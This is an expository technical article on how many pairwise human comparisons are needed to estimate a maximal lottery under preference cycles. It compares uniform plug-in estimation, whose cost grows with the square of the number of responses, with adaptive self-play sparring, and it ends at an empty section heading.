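# How Many Human Comparisons Are Needed to Learn a Maximal Lottery

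## Preference cycles, maximal lotteries and what it means to estimate one

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over a set of alternatives. No single alternative, and no other distribution, wins more than half of its pairwise contests against it. The idea comes from voting theory, where it gives an answer when majority preferences form a cycle and leave no natural winner. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers train language models on pairwise human judgements, which can also form cycles. Anyone who knew the exact share of people who prefer each alternative to every other could compute a maximal lottery quickly. In practice, someone has to estimate those shares from a finite number of comparisons, and the number needed depends a good deal on the setting.

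*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way of training on such judgements. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and choose the better one. Developers fit a reward model, a function that scores each response, to these choices. They most often use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. If annotators all held the same opinion and their answers differed only by mistake, this would be ordinary statistical estimation. Halpern and colleagues argue that when annotators really disagree, fitting one score to their answers aggregates their preferences, much as a voting rule does.

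### The preference matrix and majority cycles

For one prompt with K possible responses, the preference matrix P is a K-by-K table whose entry P(i,j) is the probability that a randomly drawn judge prefers response i to response j. The judge has to pick one of the two, so P(i,j) + P(j,i) = 1, and the diagonal entries are 1/2 by convention. The same kind of table can compare K songs, K search rankings or, if the prompt is also random, K complete language models.

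The margin, M(i,j) = P(i,j) − P(j,i) = 2P(i,j) − 1, is often easier to work with. It runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when a majority prefers i to j. A 60% win rate is a margin of 0.2. Swapping the two responses flips the sign, so M(j,i) = −M(i,j), which is called skew-symmetry.

A Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French theorist, is a response that a majority prefers to every other response. There may be none, even if each judge is perfectly consistent. Three judges and three responses are enough:

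| Judge | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Judges 1 and 3 prefer A to B, judges 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and judges 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each contest has a two-thirds majority, a margin of 1/3. Whichever response a developer picks, two of the three judges prefer the same alternative. No scores can match these majorities, since A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no exact ties, scores that agree with every majority exist if and only if the majorities contain no cycle.

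How often this happens is less clear. Liu and colleagues drew random mixes of the six possible rankings of three responses and found that about 6% of the mixes were cyclic. For political elections, *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) cites a review of 37 empirical studies, which concluded that the paradox is probably not widespread. But elections have few candidates. In simulations the paper also cites, with 15 voters and a standard spatial model of opinion, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three alternatives and 59% of the time with fifty. Liu and colleagues also show that, for a fixed number of labelers with randomly drawn rankings, the probability of a Condorcet winner goes to zero as the number of responses K grows, roughly as 1/√K with three labelers and almost as fast as 1/K with many. Their theorem assumes that no response is more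 than a fixed factor more attractive than any other. That is plausible when the responses are all competent answers to a question of taste, but not when one is correct and the rest are wrong. How common the problem is for language models therefore remains uncertain, though a large K makes it more likely.

A preference cycle doesn't prevent us from choosing a target if one response beats all the others. In a four-response example from Liu and colleagues, the first three responses beat one another in a cycle, with win rates of 51%, 51% and 54%, but the fourth beats them with win rates of 53%, 52% and 51%, which makes it a Condorcet winner. We need a new kind of target only when no such response exists.

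### The maximal lottery as an equilibrium

Two players each name a response without seeing the other's choice. If the row player names i and the column player names j, the column player pays the row player M(i,j). The game is zero-sum, because one player's gain is the other's loss, and symmetric, because both players have the same options and swapping their choices swaps their payoffs. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) calls this the "Condorcet game". In the three-judge example, a player who always names A loses to an opponent who names C, so it is better to randomise.

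The row player's mixture p gives probability pᵢ to response i, and the opponent's mixture q gives probability qⱼ to response j. The row player's expected payoff is the sum of pᵢ qⱼ M(i,j) over all pairs, or pᵀMq in matrix notation. A response drawn from p beats a response drawn from q with probability 1/2 + pᵀMq/2 (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*). A maximal lottery is a mixture p with pᵀMq ≥ 0 for every q. Checking p against each of the K single responses is enough, because the win rate against a mixture is an average of win rates against single responses.

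Such a mixture always exists. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that in any finite zero-sum game the largest expected payoff that the row player can guarantee equals the smallest to which the column player can limit it:

max over p of min over q of pᵀMq = min over q of max over p of pᵀMq = v.

If the players swap seats, skew-symmetry changes the sign of the payoffs, so the value of the game becomes −v. But the seats are identical, so the value must still be v, and therefore v = 0. The row player thus has a mixture whose expected margin is never below zero, which means a win rate of at least one half whatever the column player chooses. The argument assumes only that the two entries of P for each pair add up to one, so it holds whether or not the judges are consistent and whatever pattern the majorities form.

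Suppose response 1 beats response 2 with probability 0.6, response 2 beats response 3 with probability 0.7, and response 3 beats response 1 with probability 0.7. The maximal lottery gives the three responses probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. It wins against response 1 with probability 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.5, and the corresponding sums for responses 2 and 3 are also 0.5. In any three-way cycle, each response's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. Response 3 gets the least weight because responses 1 and 2 are the most closely matched pair.

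For larger K, one can find a maximal lottery by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem for which fast methods exist, so computation is not the obstacle once P is known. The variables are p₁, …, p_K and a number w. The aim is to maximise w, subject to the probabilities being non-negative and adding up to one, and the sum of pᵢ P(i,j) over i being at least w for each response j. At the optimum, w equals 1/2.

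If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it probability one. If there is none and no contest is an exact tie, Liu and colleagues show that the lottery must spread over at least three responses. The responses with positive probability form its support, which tends to be small. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with up to 30 alternatives in which the average support had fewer than four members. They also note that the maximal lottery is almost always unique, and is guaranteed to be unique when the number of voters is odd.

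The win rate of a mixture is the average of the win rates of its parts only if judges compare single draws. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two driving policies, one comfortable and one fast, where 60% of people prefer the comfortable one. A policy that randomises equally between them can be more popular than either, because people judge it as a whole and find it acceptable on both counts. The averaging holds for an annotator who reads two texts, since each text is a single draw, but it may not hold for someone who uses a randomising model for months.

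### History of the concept

Germain Kreweras first considered maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied them in depth in 1984. Kreweras used only the direction of each majority, so a 51% majority counted as much as a 99% one. Fishburn's more general treatment also covers the version with margins, which is now the usual one. According to Brandl and colleagues, economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists have each since rediscovered the idea or a variant of it.

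Brandl and colleagues gave the main argument for preferring maximal lotteries to other rules, which starts from two requirements. Population-consistency requires that if two separate groups of voters would both choose a given lottery, the two groups together choose it as well. Composition-consistency requires that adding variants of one alternative leaves the probabilities of all the others unchanged, and that the variants divide their joint probability as they would if they were the only candidates. No deterministic rule satisfies both requirements. Under mild conditions such as continuity, the only randomised rule that does is the one that returns the maximal lotteries. Composition-consistency is appealing for language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer, but it covers only paraphrases that judges rank identically against every other answer. Halpern and colleagues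 warn that a slightly different paraphrase can still shift the lottery.

Maximal lotteries entered machine learning through *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015), which called them von Neumann winners and defined them as randomised choices that beat or tie every other. The paper studied problems such as web search, where a system repeatedly shows a user two options and observes which one the user prefers. Most earlier work had assumed a Condorcet winner, which Dudík and colleagues thought unrealistic for large sets of options. They also applied the von Neumann winner to whole policies, rules that map each situation to an action, instead of to single actions. Nash learning from human feedback does the same with language models as the policies.

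### Low exploitability and closeness to the true mixture

There are two ways to measure the error in an estimated mixture. The first is exploitability, written ε, which is how far the best opposing response's win rate against the mixture exceeds one half. A maximal lottery has exploitability zero. The second is the distance between the estimated probabilities and the true ones.

In the example with win rates of 60%, 70% and 70%, a developer who gave each response probability 1/3 would put 13 percentage points too much on response 3. The best reply is response 2, which wins 53.3% of the time, so the exploitability is 0.033. If every margin shrinks to a tenth of its size, the win rates become 51%, 52% and 52%. The maximal lottery is still 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the equal mixture is as far from it as before, but the mixture's exploitability falls to 0.0033. So when majorities are narrow, a mixture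 can be nearly unbeatable even if its weights are far from those of the maximal lottery.

Low exploitability is also easier to achieve than accurate weights. Suppose every entry of an estimated matrix is within η of the truth. Under the estimated matrix, its maximal lottery wins at least half the time against every response. The win rate is an average of matrix entries, so the true win rate is at most η lower than the estimate, and the lottery's exploitability is at most η. The weights have no similar guarantee, because they can change substantially after a small change in the matrix, as Bhatia and colleagues note of equilibria in general.

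A developer who wants a model that no rival beats on average needs only low exploitability. Someone who uses the support as the top tier of a leaderboard, as Khalaf and colleagues describe, needs to know which responses belong in it, which low exploitability does not guarantee.

Even without noise, an approximate solution can take fewer queries than an exact one. *Towards Characterizing the First-order Query Complexity of Learning (Approximate) Nash Equilibria* (Hadiji, Sachs and colleagues, 2023) studies K-by-K zero-sum games in which each query reveals the exact expected payoff of every action against the opponent's current mixture. Finding an exact equilibrium takes a number of queries proportional to K, about as many as reading the whole matrix. For an ε-approximate equilibrium, the best known upper bound is of order (ln K)/ε or K, whichever is smaller. These counts do not carry over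 to human comparisons, because a comparison gives only one noisy answer about one pair, which is far less information than one of these queries provides.

### Counting comparisons

A human judge comparing i with j picks i with probability P(i,j). The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) estimates that probability by the share of these comparisons that i has won. After t independent comparisons of one pair, the standard error is at most 1/(2√t), which is five percentage points after 100 comparisons and half a point after 10,000. Halving the error requires four times as many comparisons, which is why many results contain the factor 1/ε².

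The sample complexity of a method is the number n of comparisons it needs to reach exploitability ε with a stated probability, such as 95%. Under uniform sampling, the learner draws pairs at random, regardless of earlier answers. Under adaptive sampling, it chooses each pair based on earlier answers and can stop comparing responses that no longer matter. Work on adaptive methods often reports regret instead, a running total that increases more when poor responses are compared, whereas sample complexity counts every comparison equally.

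Throughout, K is the number of responses, n the number of comparisons, ε the exploitability measured in win rates, and d the number of features in models that describe each response by a list of numbers. Notation varies between papers, so a bound that grows with d, m or n may be a bound in the number of responses. The scale of ε also varies. Dudík and colleagues define it on margins, so their ε of 0.02 is an ε of 0.01 here. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) adds up what both players could gain by deviating, as is usual in game theory. That sum is four times the ε used here when the payoffs are margins and both players use the same mixture.

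| Work | Number of responses | Entries of the matrix | Other letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dudík and colleagues | K | margins, under the name P | m is the number of exploration rounds |
| Bhatia and colleagues | d | win probabilities | k is the number of criteria |
| Busa-Fekete and colleagues | K | win probabilities, under the name Q | Δ is half the margin |
| Liu and colleagues | n | win probabilities | m is the number of labelers |
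| Khalaf and colleagues | m | margins | n with two subscripts counts the comparisons of one pair |

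## Comparing randomly chosen pairs: the cost grows with the square of the number of responses

The most direct way to estimate a maximal lottery is to measure the whole preference matrix and then solve the game as if the measurements were exact. Statisticians call this a plug-in estimator, and Bhatia and colleagues analyse it for uniform sampling.

Choosing pairs at random usually wastes comparisons, but it is easy to organise. Dudík and colleagues point out that large industrial systems often lack the infrastructure to revise a sampling plan as answers arrive, and that upgrading them may not be feasible soon.

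### The plug-in estimator

K responses form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four responses, 45 for ten and 4,950 for a hundred. For each pair with i < j, the estimate P̂(i,j) is the fraction of their comparisons that i won. The reverse entry P̂(j,i) is 1 − P̂(i,j), and the diagonal entries are 1/2. The second step is to solve the linear program for a maximal lottery using P̂ instead of P. The solution, p̂, is the estimated lottery. Khalaf and colleagues start from the same kind of win counts when they compare language models.

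The true win rates in the earlier cycle are 60%, 70% and 70%. If 100 comparisons of each pair give 55, 74 and 66 wins, the maximal lottery of the estimated matrix is roughly 0.53, 0.36 and 0.11, instead of the true 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Under the true win rates, the best reply to the estimated lottery is response 3, which wins 53.6% of the time. The exploitability is therefore 0.036, even though one weight is off by 13 percentage points.

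If a pair never comes up, the formula in Bhatia and colleagues records a zero, as if the lower-numbered response always lost. A cautious user would enter 1/2 instead. With a hundred responses, random draws take about 45,000 comparisons on average to cover every pair. The guarantees below require far more comparisons than that, so the choice between 0 and 1/2 doesn't affect them.

### From errors in the matrix to exploitability

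As explained above, if no entry of P̂ is off by more than η, the exploitability of p̂ is at most η. In symbols, the true win rate of p̂ against any response j satisfies

Σᵢ p̂ᵢ P(i,j) ≥ Σᵢ p̂ᵢ (P̂(i,j) − η)

= Σᵢ p̂ᵢ P̂(i,j) − η

≥ 1/2 − η.

The last step requires P̂ to be a preference matrix, with P̂(i,j) + P̂(j,i) = 1, so that the estimated game also has value one half.

In general, we cannot guarantee an exploitability below η. Suppose the first of two responses truly wins 45% of the time but wins 51% of the time in the sample. The estimated lottery puts all its probability on the first response, so its exploitability is 0.05, while the entry error is 0.06.

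The published perturbation bounds are twice as large. Bhatia and colleagues prove an upper bound of 2η for a more general problem, which agrees with an earlier lemma of Dudík and colleagues. Their arguments count the error twice, once for the error in estimating how well the chosen mixture performs, and once for a possible error in estimating the best value that any mixture can reach. With ordinary preference matrices, the second error is zero if the two entries for each pair in P̂ add up to one. Halving the error bound cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of four.

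The same method works for games without this symmetry. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games*, show that 8 ln(2mK/δ)/ε² noisy observations of each entry are enough to find an ε-approximate equilibrium of an m-by-K game with probability 1 − δ. ε is in units of payoff, and the constant 8 includes the factor of four from counting the error twice.

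### How many comparisons are enough

It remains to make every entry accurate at once. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expectation, covers a single pair. After t comparisons, the observed frequency is off by more than ε with probability at most 2exp(−2tε²). The union bound covers all the pairs together, because the chance that at least one of them fails is no larger than the sum of the individual chances, K(K − 1)exp(−2tε²). Setting this sum equal to δ gives the number of comparisons per pair,

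t = ln(K(K − 1)/δ) / (2ε²),

and the total is n = t × K(K − 1)/2. For an exploitability of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05.

| Responses (K) | Pairs | Comparisons per pair | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1,097 | about 6,600 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,500 | 67,500 |
| 30 | 435 | 1,953 | about 850,000 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 2,440 | about 12 million |

From the first row to the last, the number of comparisons per pair slightly more than doubles while the number of pairs grows 825-fold, so nearly all of the growth in the total comes from the square of the number of responses. The accuracy is also modest, since at an exploitability of 0.05 some rival can still win 55% of the time. Lowering the exploitability to 0.01 multiplies every total by 25, so ten responses need about 1.7 million comparisons.

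The table is for the case where every pair comes up equally often, which random drawing only approximates. To account for this, Bhatia and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality a second time, to the number of times each pair appears. Once n exceeds a constant times K² ln(K/δ), every pair is very likely to appear between 0.5 and 1.5 times as often as expected. The upper bound for random pairs is then of order K² ln(K/δ)/ε², where K² is the number of unknown entries, up to a constant.

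Dudík and colleagues had already obtained the K²/ε² rate in 2015, for uniform exploration with context. Their learner chooses among policies, but K is the number of actions, and the rate depends only logarithmically on the number of policies. One comparison of two actions gives information about every pair of policies that would have chosen those actions, so the learner doesn't have to compare each pair of policies separately.

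The totals in the table are sufficient, but may well be more than a developer needs. Hoeffding's inequality treats every pair's outcome as if it were as unpredictable as a coin toss, and the union bound adds the failure probabilities as if no two failures ever coincided. The perturbation bound uses the largest single error, although the lottery's win rate averages over several entries. A developer could also need fewer judges by having each one rank all K responses, since a full ranking gives an answer for every pair.

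### Whether the square is necessary

Bhatia and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order as their upper bound, but for the more general problem in which judges compare responses on k separate criteria, such as speed and comfort. There are then k preference matrices, and a mixture has a win rate on each. There may be no mixture that reaches one half on all of them. Suppose everyone finds response 1 faster and response 2 more comfortable. A mixture that gives response 1 probability p wins p/2 of its speed contests against response 1 and (1 − p)/2 of its comfort contests against response 2, and these two shares cannot both reach one half.

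The designer therefore chooses a target set of acceptable combinations of win rates. The Blackwell winner is the mixture whose win rates stay closest to that set against the worst opponent. In the example, suppose the target is one half on both criteria and distance is the larger of the two shortfalls. The Blackwell winner is then the equal mixture, which falls short by a quarter. With a single criterion and a target of one half, the Blackwell winner is a maximal lottery. It is named after David Blackwell, who in 1956 extended von Neumann's theory to games with several payoffs.

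For every estimator, there is a set of preference matrices on which the expected error is at least of order √(K²k/n). This lower bound holds when there are at least four responses and at least two criteria, the target is one half on every criterion, and n is at least of order K⁴k. The upper bound for the plug-in estimator matches it up to a logarithmic factor, so no other method could have a much smaller worst-case error.

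The proof compares two sets of matrices that differ in only one pair of responses. In the first set, the pair ties on every criterion. In the second, one criterion favours one member of the pair by a small amount, γ/K, and another criterion favours the other member by the same amount. In both sets, the remaining responses form pairs with the same kind of conflict but a larger size, γ, which makes them unattractive. The smallest shortfall any mixture can achieve is zero in the first set and about γ/(3K) in the second, and only comparisons of the one differing pair can distinguish the two sets.

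Both main conditions limit what follows from the theorem. With the constants in the proof, it starts to apply at about K⁴k/8 comparisons, where it guarantees an error of only about 0.04/K. For a hundred responses, it therefore concerns errors below 0.0004, much finer than most people would ask of human judgements. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the condition on n to their construction and leave its improvement as an open problem. The need for two criteria is more fundamental, because the proof relies on two instances that differ in the best achievable value. With one criterion, some mixture always reaches one half, so they cannot differ.

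For a single criterion, a simpler argument works at ordinary accuracies. Suppose responses 1 and 2 each beat every other response 75% of the time. Response 1 beats response 2 with probability either 1/2 + 2ε or 1/2 − 2ε, and the learner doesn't know which. If response 1 is stronger, a mixture with exploitability below ε must give response 2 less than half the weight. If response 2 is stronger, the mixture must give response 1 less than half. A mixture can meet both conditions only by giving some weight to the other responses, which makes it easier to beat. So for small ε, no mixture has exploitability below ε in both cases.

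The learner therefore has to find out which of the two is better. Comparisons that involve any other response don't help, because their outcomes have the same probabilities in both cases. Telling the cases apart takes of order 1/ε² comparisons of that pair, and uniform sampling draws it on average once every K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so the total is of order K²/ε². Such a matrix is plausible, since it only requires two strong responses of similar quality among many weaker ones.

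For ε = 0.05, the two leading responses split 60 to 40, and about 65 direct comparisons identify the better one with 95% confidence. If pairs are sampled uniformly, this takes about 2,900 comparisons in total for ten responses and about 320,000 for a hundred. The table lists 67,500 and 12 million as sufficient totals. The true worst-case requirement lies in this wide range, and both ends of the range grow with the square of K.

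The argument depends on sampling pairs uniformly. A learner that chooses its own pairs would soon stop comparing the weaker responses, and adaptive methods reduce the growth in the number of comparisons from K² to K.

### Matrices that need fewer comparisons

When the lottery spreads its weight over many responses, the errors in the matrix partly cancel. The error in entry (i,j) is Z(i,j) = P̂(i,j) − P(i,j). If the estimated lottery p̂ gives every response positive probability, it ties with each of them in the estimated game, so its true win rate against response j is 1/2 − Σᵢ p̂ᵢ Z(i,j). With enough data p̂ is close to the true lottery p, so the exploitability is close to the largest of the weighted sums Σᵢ pᵢ Z(i,j). Each sum averages independent errors of both signs, so it is typically smaller than the largest single error.

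The size of the effect depends on

σ² = max over j of Σᵢ pᵢ² P(i,j)(1 − P(i,j)).

Bhatia and colleagues show that the exploitability of the plug-in estimator is at most of order √(σ²K² ln(K/δ)/n) when n is large enough and the maximal lottery is unique and gives every response positive probability. The number of comparisons this bound requires for a given exploitability is proportional to σ², which is at most 1/4. In the cycle with win rates of 60%, 70% and 70%, σ² is 0.087, about a third of that maximum.

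The main example generalises rock-paper-scissors. An odd number K of responses are arranged in a circle, and each one loses to the (K − 1)/2 responses that follow it and beats the (K − 1)/2 that precede it. The stronger response in each pair wins 75% of the time. By symmetry, the maximal lottery gives every response probability 1/K. σ² is therefore at most 1/K² + 3/(16K), so the plug-in estimator needs only on the order of K/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. This reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of K without changing the sampling or the estimator, and the user doesn't need to know in advance that the matrix is easy.

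Two things make savings of this size unlikely in practice.

 

The first difficulty is that the theorem applies only when n is "large enough". The proof needs enough data to identify which constraints of the linear program bind, and the sufficient n grows roughly as K³ ln K divided by the square of a gap that depends on the matrix. At that n, the error bound is already about 1/K or less. For a hundred responses, the theorem therefore establishes the saving only for exploitabilities of about one percentage point or less, though the faster rate may begin at a smaller n than the proof requires. The second difficulty is that maximal lotteries tend to have small supports, and averaging over three or four errors saves at most a constant factor.

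Maiti and colleagues study easy and hard instances of general zero-sum games in which one player has only two options. For some of these games, it takes only on the order of 1/ε samples to find an ε-good pair of mixtures, meaning one whose payoff is within ε of the value of the game. Finding an ε-approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating, can take more. The faster rate doesn't help with preference matrices, because two players who use the same mixture always split their contests evenly and so reach the value of the game without any comparisons. Low exploitability corresponds to the harder goal of approximate equilibrium. Where the equilibrium is a single option for each player, as with a Condorcet winner, Maiti and colleagues find that wide gaps between options reduce the number of samples needed, much as they do when a learner looks for the best of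 several noisy rewards. A preference cycle gives both players at least three options, and Maiti and colleagues leave such games to future work.

### A blended policy that beat the overall winner

These counts all assume that a mixture's win rate is the average of the win rates of its parts. Bhatia and colleagues tested this assumption with a simulated self-driving car. They built five driving policies, A to E, each optimising a different reward. Policy C drove conservatively and avoided collisions, while policy E kept to the centre lane and moved ahead of other cars when it could. Fifty people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched recordings of the policies on an empty road, among cones and in traffic. They compared all ten pairs on aggressiveness, predictability, speed, conservativeness and collision risk, and said which car they would rather ride in.

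On the overall question, policy C beat every other policy, with between 57% and 75% of the votes. This made it the Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery was policy C alone. C also won under nine different weightings of the five criteria. The Blackwell winners for two target sets, which the researchers had fixed before collecting any data, were blends of policies. The first blend spread its weight fairly widely. The second, R2, put 65% of its weight on policy E, 31% on policy C and almost none on the rest.

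In a second round, 41 people compared the two blends with the original policies. C beat the first blend with 71% of the votes but lost to the second, R2, which 66% preferred. Bhatia and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.0298 for R2's win over C, in which 14 of the 41 people chose C.

This could not happen if a mixture's win rate were the average of its policies' win rates. Policy C beat each of the other four, so every mixture of the five would then win at most half of its contests against C. The published win rates also allow a more exact prediction, which is the average of the five policies' overall win rates, weighted as in R2.

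| Opponent of R2 | Win rate predicted by averaging | Win rate observed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 68% | 66% |
| B | 56% | 73% |
| C | 42% | 66% |
| D | 53% | 56% |
| E | 53% | 51% |

The average predicts the results against A, D and E well, but it is too low by 17 percentage points against B and 24 against C. Blending is not popular in itself, however, since the first blend won only 29% against C, where the same calculation predicts 40%.

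The statistical evidence is weak. The hypothesis was that at least one of the two blends would beat C, so a simple correction for two attempts doubles the p-value to about 0.06. The two rounds may also have involved different people, although the researchers recruited both groups in the United States and started both rounds at the same time on the same day of the week.

The experiment's design helps explain the result. The car drew a new policy from the mixture every 18 time steps, and the longer drives lasted 80 steps, so viewers were judging a new way of driving that could switch between cautious and opportunistic behaviour within a single drive. If the car had drawn one policy at the start and kept to it, each viewer would have compared C with one of the original five policies, and the averaging would have held by the ordinary rules of probability.

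One remedy is to add each blend to the preference matrix as another response with its own win rates, which makes the averaging valid again for single draws. But adding the two blends to the five original policies raises the number of pairs from 10 to 21, and someone could add any number of further blends.

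## Choosing comparisons by self-play: the cost grows in proportion to the number of responses

Two copies of one learning algorithm can find a maximal lottery by playing the Condorcet game against each other while a human judge decides each round. Dudík and colleagues analyse this method, called sparring. It needs on the order of K ln K/ε² comparisons, whereas choosing pairs at random requires a number that grows with K².

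### One round of sparring

Each copy is a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses an option and observes only that option's reward. In round t, the row copy draws a response from its mixture pₜ, and the column copy draws one from its mixture qₜ. A judge compares the two responses. The copy whose response wins receives a reward of 1, and the other receives 0. Neither copy observes which response the other drew.

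Both copies start with equal weights and shift weight towards responses that win. Each comparison tests only one of a copy's K responses, so the copy has to correct for how often it draws each one. If the row copy draws response i with probability 0.1 and wins, it credits that response with 1/0.1 = 10 points and the others with none. Since it draws response i in a tenth of the rounds on average, the response's expected credit per round equals its win rate against the opposing mixture. In algorithms of this family, each response's weight grows exponentially with its total credit.

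Dudík and colleagues use Exp4.P, a member of the family whose guarantee holds even if an adversary sets the rewards. Sparring needs such a guarantee because each copy faces an opponent that keeps changing its mixture.

### From regret to exploitability

A copy's regret is the number of extra comparisons it would have won, on average, by naming the single best response in every round against the same opposing mixtures. Writing P(p,q) for the win rate of mixture p against mixture q, the regrets after n rounds are

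R_row = max over i of Σₜ P(i,qₜ) − Σₜ P(pₜ,qₜ),

R_col = max over j of Σₜ P(j,pₜ) − Σₜ P(qₜ,pₜ).

Let p̄ and q̄ be the averages of the two copies' mixtures over the n rounds. Because win rates average over a mixture, the sum of P(j,pₜ) over all rounds equals n × P(j,p̄). In every round P(pₜ,qₜ) + P(qₜ,pₜ) = 1, so the two subtracted sums add up to n. Adding the regrets therefore gives

R_row + R_col = n × [max over i of P(i,q̄) − 1/2] + n × [max over j of P(j,p̄) − 1/2].

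The bracketed terms are the exploitabilities of q̄ and p̄. Neither can be negative, because every mixture ties with itself, so at least one response wins at least half its contests against the mixture. The exploitability of p̄ is therefore at most (R_row + R_col)/n. Tsuchiya (2026), in *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games*, gives the same identity for zero-sum games in general and credits the link between regret and equilibrium to Freund and Schapire (1999).

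Suppose that after 10,000 comparisons each copy could have won 100 more with its best single response. The two exploitabilities then add up to 0.02, so no response wins more than 52% of the time against either average. An equal blend of p̄ and q̄ has an exploitability of at most half the sum, or 0.01.

With high probability, the regret of Exp4.P after n comparisons is at most of order √(Kn ln K). Dividing by n bounds the exploitability at order √(K ln K/n), so on the order of K ln K/ε² comparisons are enough to reach an exploitability of ε.

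The square root comes from the noise and from seeing only one result per round. Tsuchiya notes that with the exact, noiseless queries described earlier, known algorithms keep both regrets at order ln K however long the game lasts, so the averages converge at a rate of (ln K)/n.

### Why self-play needs fewer comparisons

Self-play needs fewer comparisons because it never learns most of the preference matrix. The row copy needs only K quantities, the win rates of the K responses against the mixtures that the column copy plays. Self-play may never compare two weak responses with each other, and this doesn't make the final mixture worse.

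In the earlier example of two strong responses among many weak ones, random sampling rarely draws the one informative pair. In sparring, the weak responses usually lose to the strong ones, so before long both copies rarely draw them, and most of the remaining comparisons are between the two strong responses. Real preference matrices may often have few strong contenders. Dudík and colleagues sampled more than a million matrices from a set of 136 search-ranking methods, using simulated clicks instead of judges, and found no maximal lottery that gave weight to more than five methods.

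Choosing pairs adaptively does not by itself guarantee the lower rate. *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2021) describes an adaptive method that keeps a separate estimate and confidence interval for every pair. Its regret bound is of order K√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, which corresponds to K²/ε² comparisons, the same growth as for random pairs. The method may do better than this bound, which adds up a separate contribution from each entry of the matrix.

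For a modest number of responses, the constants matter more than the growth rate. Dudík and colleagues quote a regret bound for Exp4.P with a constant of 12 on the margin scale, or 6 when regret counts comparisons won. With this bound, about 36K ln(2K/δ)/ε² comparisons are enough if the developer uses the equal blend of p̄ and q̄, ignoring smaller terms. The table compares this with the earlier guarantee for equally sampled pairs, at an exploitability of 0.05 and 95% confidence.

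| Responses (K) | Equally sampled pairs | Sparring |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67,500 | about 860,000 |
| 100 | about 12 million | about 12 million |
| 1,000 | about 1.7 billion | about 150 million |

Going by these guarantees, sparring is worth using only when there are more than about a hundred responses. But both columns give upper bounds, and a careful implementation of either method could need far fewer comparisons, so the actual threshold may be different.

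### How far adaptive sampling can go

No method of choosing pairs can reduce the growth below K/ε². Suppose one hidden response beats each of the others with probability 1/2 + 2ε, and the others all tie with one another. Against a mixture that gives the hidden response probability h, that response wins 1/2 + 2ε(1 − h) of its comparisons. The mixture's exploitability is below ε only if h is more than 1/2, so a successful learner has to find the hidden response.

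When two ordinary responses are compared, each wins with probability 1/2. The learner can therefore recognise the hidden response only from comparisons that include it, and it needs on the order of 1/ε² of them to distinguish a win rate of 1/2 + 2ε from 1/2. Any of the K responses could be the hidden one, and each comparison tests only two, so the total is at least of order K/ε². This bound does not depend on preference cycles, because the hidden response is a Condorcet winner.

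For ε = 0.05, the hidden response wins 60% of the time. Distinguishing a 60% win rate from 50%, with a 5% risk of error in each direction, takes about 270 comparisons. Each comparison tests two responses, so testing a hundred responses this thoroughly takes about 13,500 comparisons, roughly a thousandth of the 12 million in the table. Most of that gap must come from the constants in the upper bound, since ln K is less than 5.

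Abe, Ariu and Wang (2026), in *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, prove a lower bound that includes the logarithm. They measure the cumulative duality gap, which adds up, over all rounds, what both players could have gained by switching to their best replies. For any learning method and any number of rounds n, there is a game with K ≥ 4 actions per player in which the expected cumulative gap is at least

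(1/8192) × min{Rn/K, σ√(Kn ln K)}.

Payoffs in this game lie between −R and R, and the noise has standard deviation σ. The game has only one equilibrium, which gives every action positive probability.

The theorem rules out a learner whose strategies have a gap well below order √(K ln K/t) in every round t of every such game. As stated, it doesn't limit the quality of a single final output, because a learner may play poor strategies while it gathers information and then report a good one. A large cumulative gap also doesn't imply that the average of the strategies is poor, because the average's gap is at most the cumulative gap divided by n and can be much smaller.

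The proof supports a stronger conclusion than the theorem. In each round, it bounds the expected gap of whatever strategy the column player computes from the answers so far, even if no one plays it. The same reasoning therefore bounds the expected gap of a final output in these games.

The result does not settle the matter for maximal lotteries. Its hard games are general zero-sum games, in which each row has its own unknown bonus and the row player earns extra by matching the column player's action. These games are not preference matrices, so ln K might still be avoidable for preference matrices. The bound is also tiny. Per round, it never exceeds R/(8192K), which is about one millionth for a hundred actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, so it is evidence about growth rates but little help in deciding how many judges to hire.

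### The average mixture and the final mixture

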